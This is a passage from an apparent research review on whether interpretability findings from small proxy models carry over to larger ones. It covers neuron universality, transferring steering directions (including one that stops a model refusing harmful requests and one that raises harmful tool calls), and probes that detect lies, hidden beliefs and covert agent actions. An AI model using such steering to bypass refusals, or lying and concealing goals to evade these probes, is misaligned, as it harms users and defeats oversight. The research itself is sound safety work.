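where $m$ runs over the other four models and $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The term with the bar is the same correlation after the researchers replaced the neurons of model $m$ with random mixtures of neurons. Subtracting it removes the match that neuron $i$ would find by luck among so many candidates.

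A neuron counted as universal if the result was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with about 4% in the small GPT-2.

Models that differ only in their seed presumably get almost the same scores on any benchmark. If almost none of their neurons match, two models with similar scores can be very different inside. The few shared neurons do seem to matter, since the follow-up study *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that switching them off makes the model's predictions significantly worse. It also found that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

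Matching single neurons is a strict test, though. If one model's activations were an exact rotation of another's, both models would contain the same information even though no neuron had a counterpart. Multiplying by one matrix would convert every activation from the first model to the second, so a steering direction or a probe might still carry over.

### Carrying a direction into a larger model

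A direction from a small model usually does not even fit into a larger one. The activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, have 2,304 numbers and those of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584. To convert one to the other, researchers run the same texts through both models and fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\, h_{\text{small}} + b.$$

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a map on ten million tokens and used it to transfer steering directions from the 2B model to the 9B one. When steered with a direction for dogs, the larger model continued a sentence about confusion by mentioning a dog-catcher and "full of fleas".

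A more useful test used the direction that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The converted direction worked about as well in the 9B model as one made in that model, although the researchers averaged only 15 responses at each strength. The two kinds of direction also had similar effects on most of a set of multiple-choice tasks.

One detail of the method could mislead. A steering direction is a difference between two activation vectors, so the offset should cancel:

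$$(A h_1 + b) - (A h_2 + b) = A (h_1 - h_2).$$

Bello and colleagues' formula for converting a direction still adds the offset $b$, so every converted direction contains the same extra vector. Converting a few random directions this way would show how much of the effect comes from $b$. Bonás and colleagues leave $b$ out.

Bello and colleagues credit concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues with the same basic idea of moving steering directions between models. They say Oozeer and colleagues relied mainly on a more flexible, nonlinear map and got mixed or negative results with simple maps like the one above.

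Bonás and colleagues tried larger jumps in size in three model families. They found a direction linked to harmful tool calls in the smaller model, converted it with a map fitted only on harmless requests, and added it to the larger model's activations. They also tried subtracting it to make harmful calls rarer. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful calls.

| Models | Converted direction, added | Direction made in the larger model, added | Converted direction, subtracted |
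|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The converted direction was far better than the home-made one in Qwen and far worse in Llama. In Llama, the researchers applied the home-made direction twice as strongly, which may explain part of the difference. But they chose each strength separately on development examples, so a high strength did not guarantee a large effect.

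As a control, the researchers tested random directions, which changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the larger models, so the converted directions clearly had more effect than random ones. But they also made a direction after shuffling the labels, which removes any link between the activations and the harmful responses. In Llama 3.1 70B, this direction raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the real one did. Random directions alone would not have revealed this problem. Pushing the activations along almost any direction in which they normally vary may be enough to disrupt that model.

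The size of the effect also depended on which judge labeled the responses. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reduction in harmful calls ranged from 12 to 39 points across judges, and two AI judges disagreed on 59% of the cases they both reviewed. No human checked the labels.

Converting a direction also requires access to the larger model, which a proxy is supposed to make unnecessary. The researcher needs the larger model's activations to fit the map and its responses to choose the strength. Converting the direction can still save the work of collecting examples of rare behaviour in the larger model.

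### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a set of many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers often find features easier to interpret than neurons, so it would be useful if a small model had the same features as a large one.

Bello and colleagues compared autoencoders for the 2B and 9B Gemma models, each with 16,384 features. They looked for a matrix that converts the 9B features into the 2B ones, and measured the total error as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same shape. They consider this strong evidence that the two sets of features are closely related.

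A calculation casts doubt on that. Autoencoder features usually have length 1. If these do, the 2B features together have size $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, so an error of 114 is nearly as large as the thing it is supposed to reproduce. The 9B features have 3,584 columns, and that many unrelated columns would fit a share of about $3{,}584/16{,}384 \approx 22\%$ of the squared total by chance. The error would then be

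$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.22} \approx 113.$$

The reported error is about what unrelated features would give. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

This is perhaps unsurprising, because the comparison matched features by number. The numbering of features is arbitrary in separately trained autoencoders, just as the numbering of neurons is in separately trained models. A fairer test would first pair features that respond to the same texts, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. The steering results do not depend on this comparison.

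### Training the same kind of probe at every size

Carrying over a procedure requires less similarity between the two models, because the researcher makes a new probe in each. Most of the recent evidence comes from probes for lies, meaning false statements by a model that gives the right answer when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. They told the models to lie about trivia questions and retrained the detectors for each model. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Correlations of that size allow many exceptions, so a good result on one small model does not guarantee one on a particular large model.

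They then trained Qwen models with 27 billion weights to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three of the detectors, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
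| Classifier that uses replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave the judge an advantage.

These procedures carried over from models with 2 billion weights to models with a trillion, but failed on a different kind of lie at a single model size. A proxy study that varies only model size would miss that failure.

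The safety research group FAR.AI found the same pattern in Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used a probe during training to decide which of a model's answers an expensive, reliable reviewer should check. In Llama 3 models with the probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers with an undetected lie fell from 34% at 1B to 14% at 405B. But when they trained the probe on one dataset and used it on another, it flagged too many honest answers to be practical.

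A trend across model sizes can be an artefact of the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes in Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1B to 27B. The probes were nearly perfect on clean examples, but their performance fell sharply when the style of the text changed, and the results seemed to get worse with size. Probes trained on examples in several styles did almost perfectly on new styles at both 4B and 27B. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that deception is harder to detect in larger models, when the problem was the narrow range of styles in the training examples.

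*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) tests a truthfulness detector that reads parts of the MLP and needs no training. The detector still worked in models of 8 to 13 billion weights, and it did better in larger models of the same family.

### What a very small proxy gets wrong

Results from a small model can also mislead a researcher about which design choices matter. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained four types of probe on nine open-weight models to detect when an AI agent secretly works on a task the user did not ask for. All four types did far worse on the smallest model in each family. A researcher who tested only the smallest models might have given up on a method that works well in larger ones.

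To use these probes, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations at the reply. On Qwen3.5-2B, the choice of question changed the probe's score by up to 0.33, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models of 9B and above, it changed the score by at most 0.06. Someone tuning the method on the 2B model could have spent weeks on wording that hardly matters in a larger target model.

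Methods that score about the same on a proxy can also differ on the target model, so a researcher who picks the simplest one because of the tie may get worse results. On most of the larger models, all four types of probe scored within 0.05 of each other, and the simplest looked good enough. On Kimi K3, a very large model, the simplest type scored 0.89, while the two that combine information from many layers and tokens scored 0.98.

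Settings carry over to larger models better if they specify the desired effect and leave the exact number to the code. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to limit how far each model moved from its original behaviour during training. The usual method is a fixed penalty, but the same penalty allows different amounts of change in models of different sizes, so they fixed the amount of change and had the code adjust the penalty.

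In their steering experiments, Bonás and colleagues chose the strength separately for each model and measured it relative to the normal size of that model's activations. When they added the directions, the best strength was 8 in both the small and large Qwen models and 4 in both Llama models, but it rose from 1 in the smaller Ministral model to 2 in the larger one.

Relative depth was less dependable. The probe selected layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to about layer 65 of 80 in the 70B version, but it selected layer 78 there. In the other two model families, the layer predicted from relative depth was off by four or five layers. Having the code search for the best layer in the target model is safer than calculating it from the proxy.

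This suggests that if a researcher can run code on the target model only once or twice, the code should train a new probe there, because a probe already trained on the proxy can't adjust to the target. The code should choose the layer on one set of examples and report accuracy on another, along with the result for shuffled labels. Teams in the EHR DREAM Challenge succeeded with a similar approach despite crude synthetic data.

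### Choosing a proxy

For an open-weight target, a researcher can often use a smaller model from the same family. The code usually needs few changes. The two models may also split text in the same way and share much of their training data, and Bello and colleagues expect directions to carry over under those conditions. They do not know how large the difference in size can be before the method stops working, and doubt that anyone can yet say whether a model with 100 million weights could be used to steer one with 70 billion.

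If memory is the only obstacle to running the target model, a compressed copy of it may be a better proxy than a smaller model from the same family. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory to about a quarter. The copy has the same layers and the same neurons in the same order, so each neuron keeps its number.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated their 70B experiment with and without this compression and found no clear difference in undetected lies. But Bonás and colleagues found that compressed copies of the small Qwen and Ministral models gave more harmful responses than the originals, while the compressed copy of Llama gave fewer. When they labelled examples using the copies' responses instead of the originals', the resulting directions still worked about as well.

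If the target model is closed, nobody outside the company can compress it, and there may be no open model in the same family. The researcher can then use a large open model from another developer, which should at least be able to do most of what the target does. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

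The gap may be wider than that figure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Even a four-month lag can be too long for a study of a skill that has only just appeared in closed models.

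Models with similar benchmark scores can also work differently inside, as the GPT-2 versions with different seeds show. Developers train their models to behave differently as well. *Telling FIBS* includes 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from China are known to make false statements. A researcher who used one of these models as a proxy for Claude or GPT might build a good detector for falsehoods the target does not tell.

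The choice of proxy model therefore depends on what the researcher hopes to carry over. A small sibling is best for debugging code and for trying to transfer a steering direction. A large open model is better for testing whether a procedure works on a capable model. To learn how models in general do something, the researcher needs to test several families, because a result that holds in Llama, Qwen and Pythia is less likely to be a quirk of one developer's training. For example, experiments on Pythia alone would not have shown that copy suppression heads can hurt.

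Testing a prediction at an intermediate size also helps. A researcher who has developed a method on Llama 3.1 8B can write down what it should show in the 70B version and test that before paying for a run on the 405B one. If the prediction fails at 70B, there is little reason to trust it at 405B. Success at 70B is weaker evidence, because an ability can appear between any two sizes, as one did between Chinchilla 7B and 70B.

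None of these studies measures how often conclusions from a small model hold in a larger one. Stanley and Totty made the comparable measurement for synthetic data, using 94 regressions. Someone could do the same for published interpretability results by repeating each experiment, with the same purpose, on a larger model from the same family and counting how many conclusions hold. Services like NDIF make this affordable for open models. Until someone does it, a researcher with a promising result from a proxy has no base rate for judging whether it will hold in the target model.
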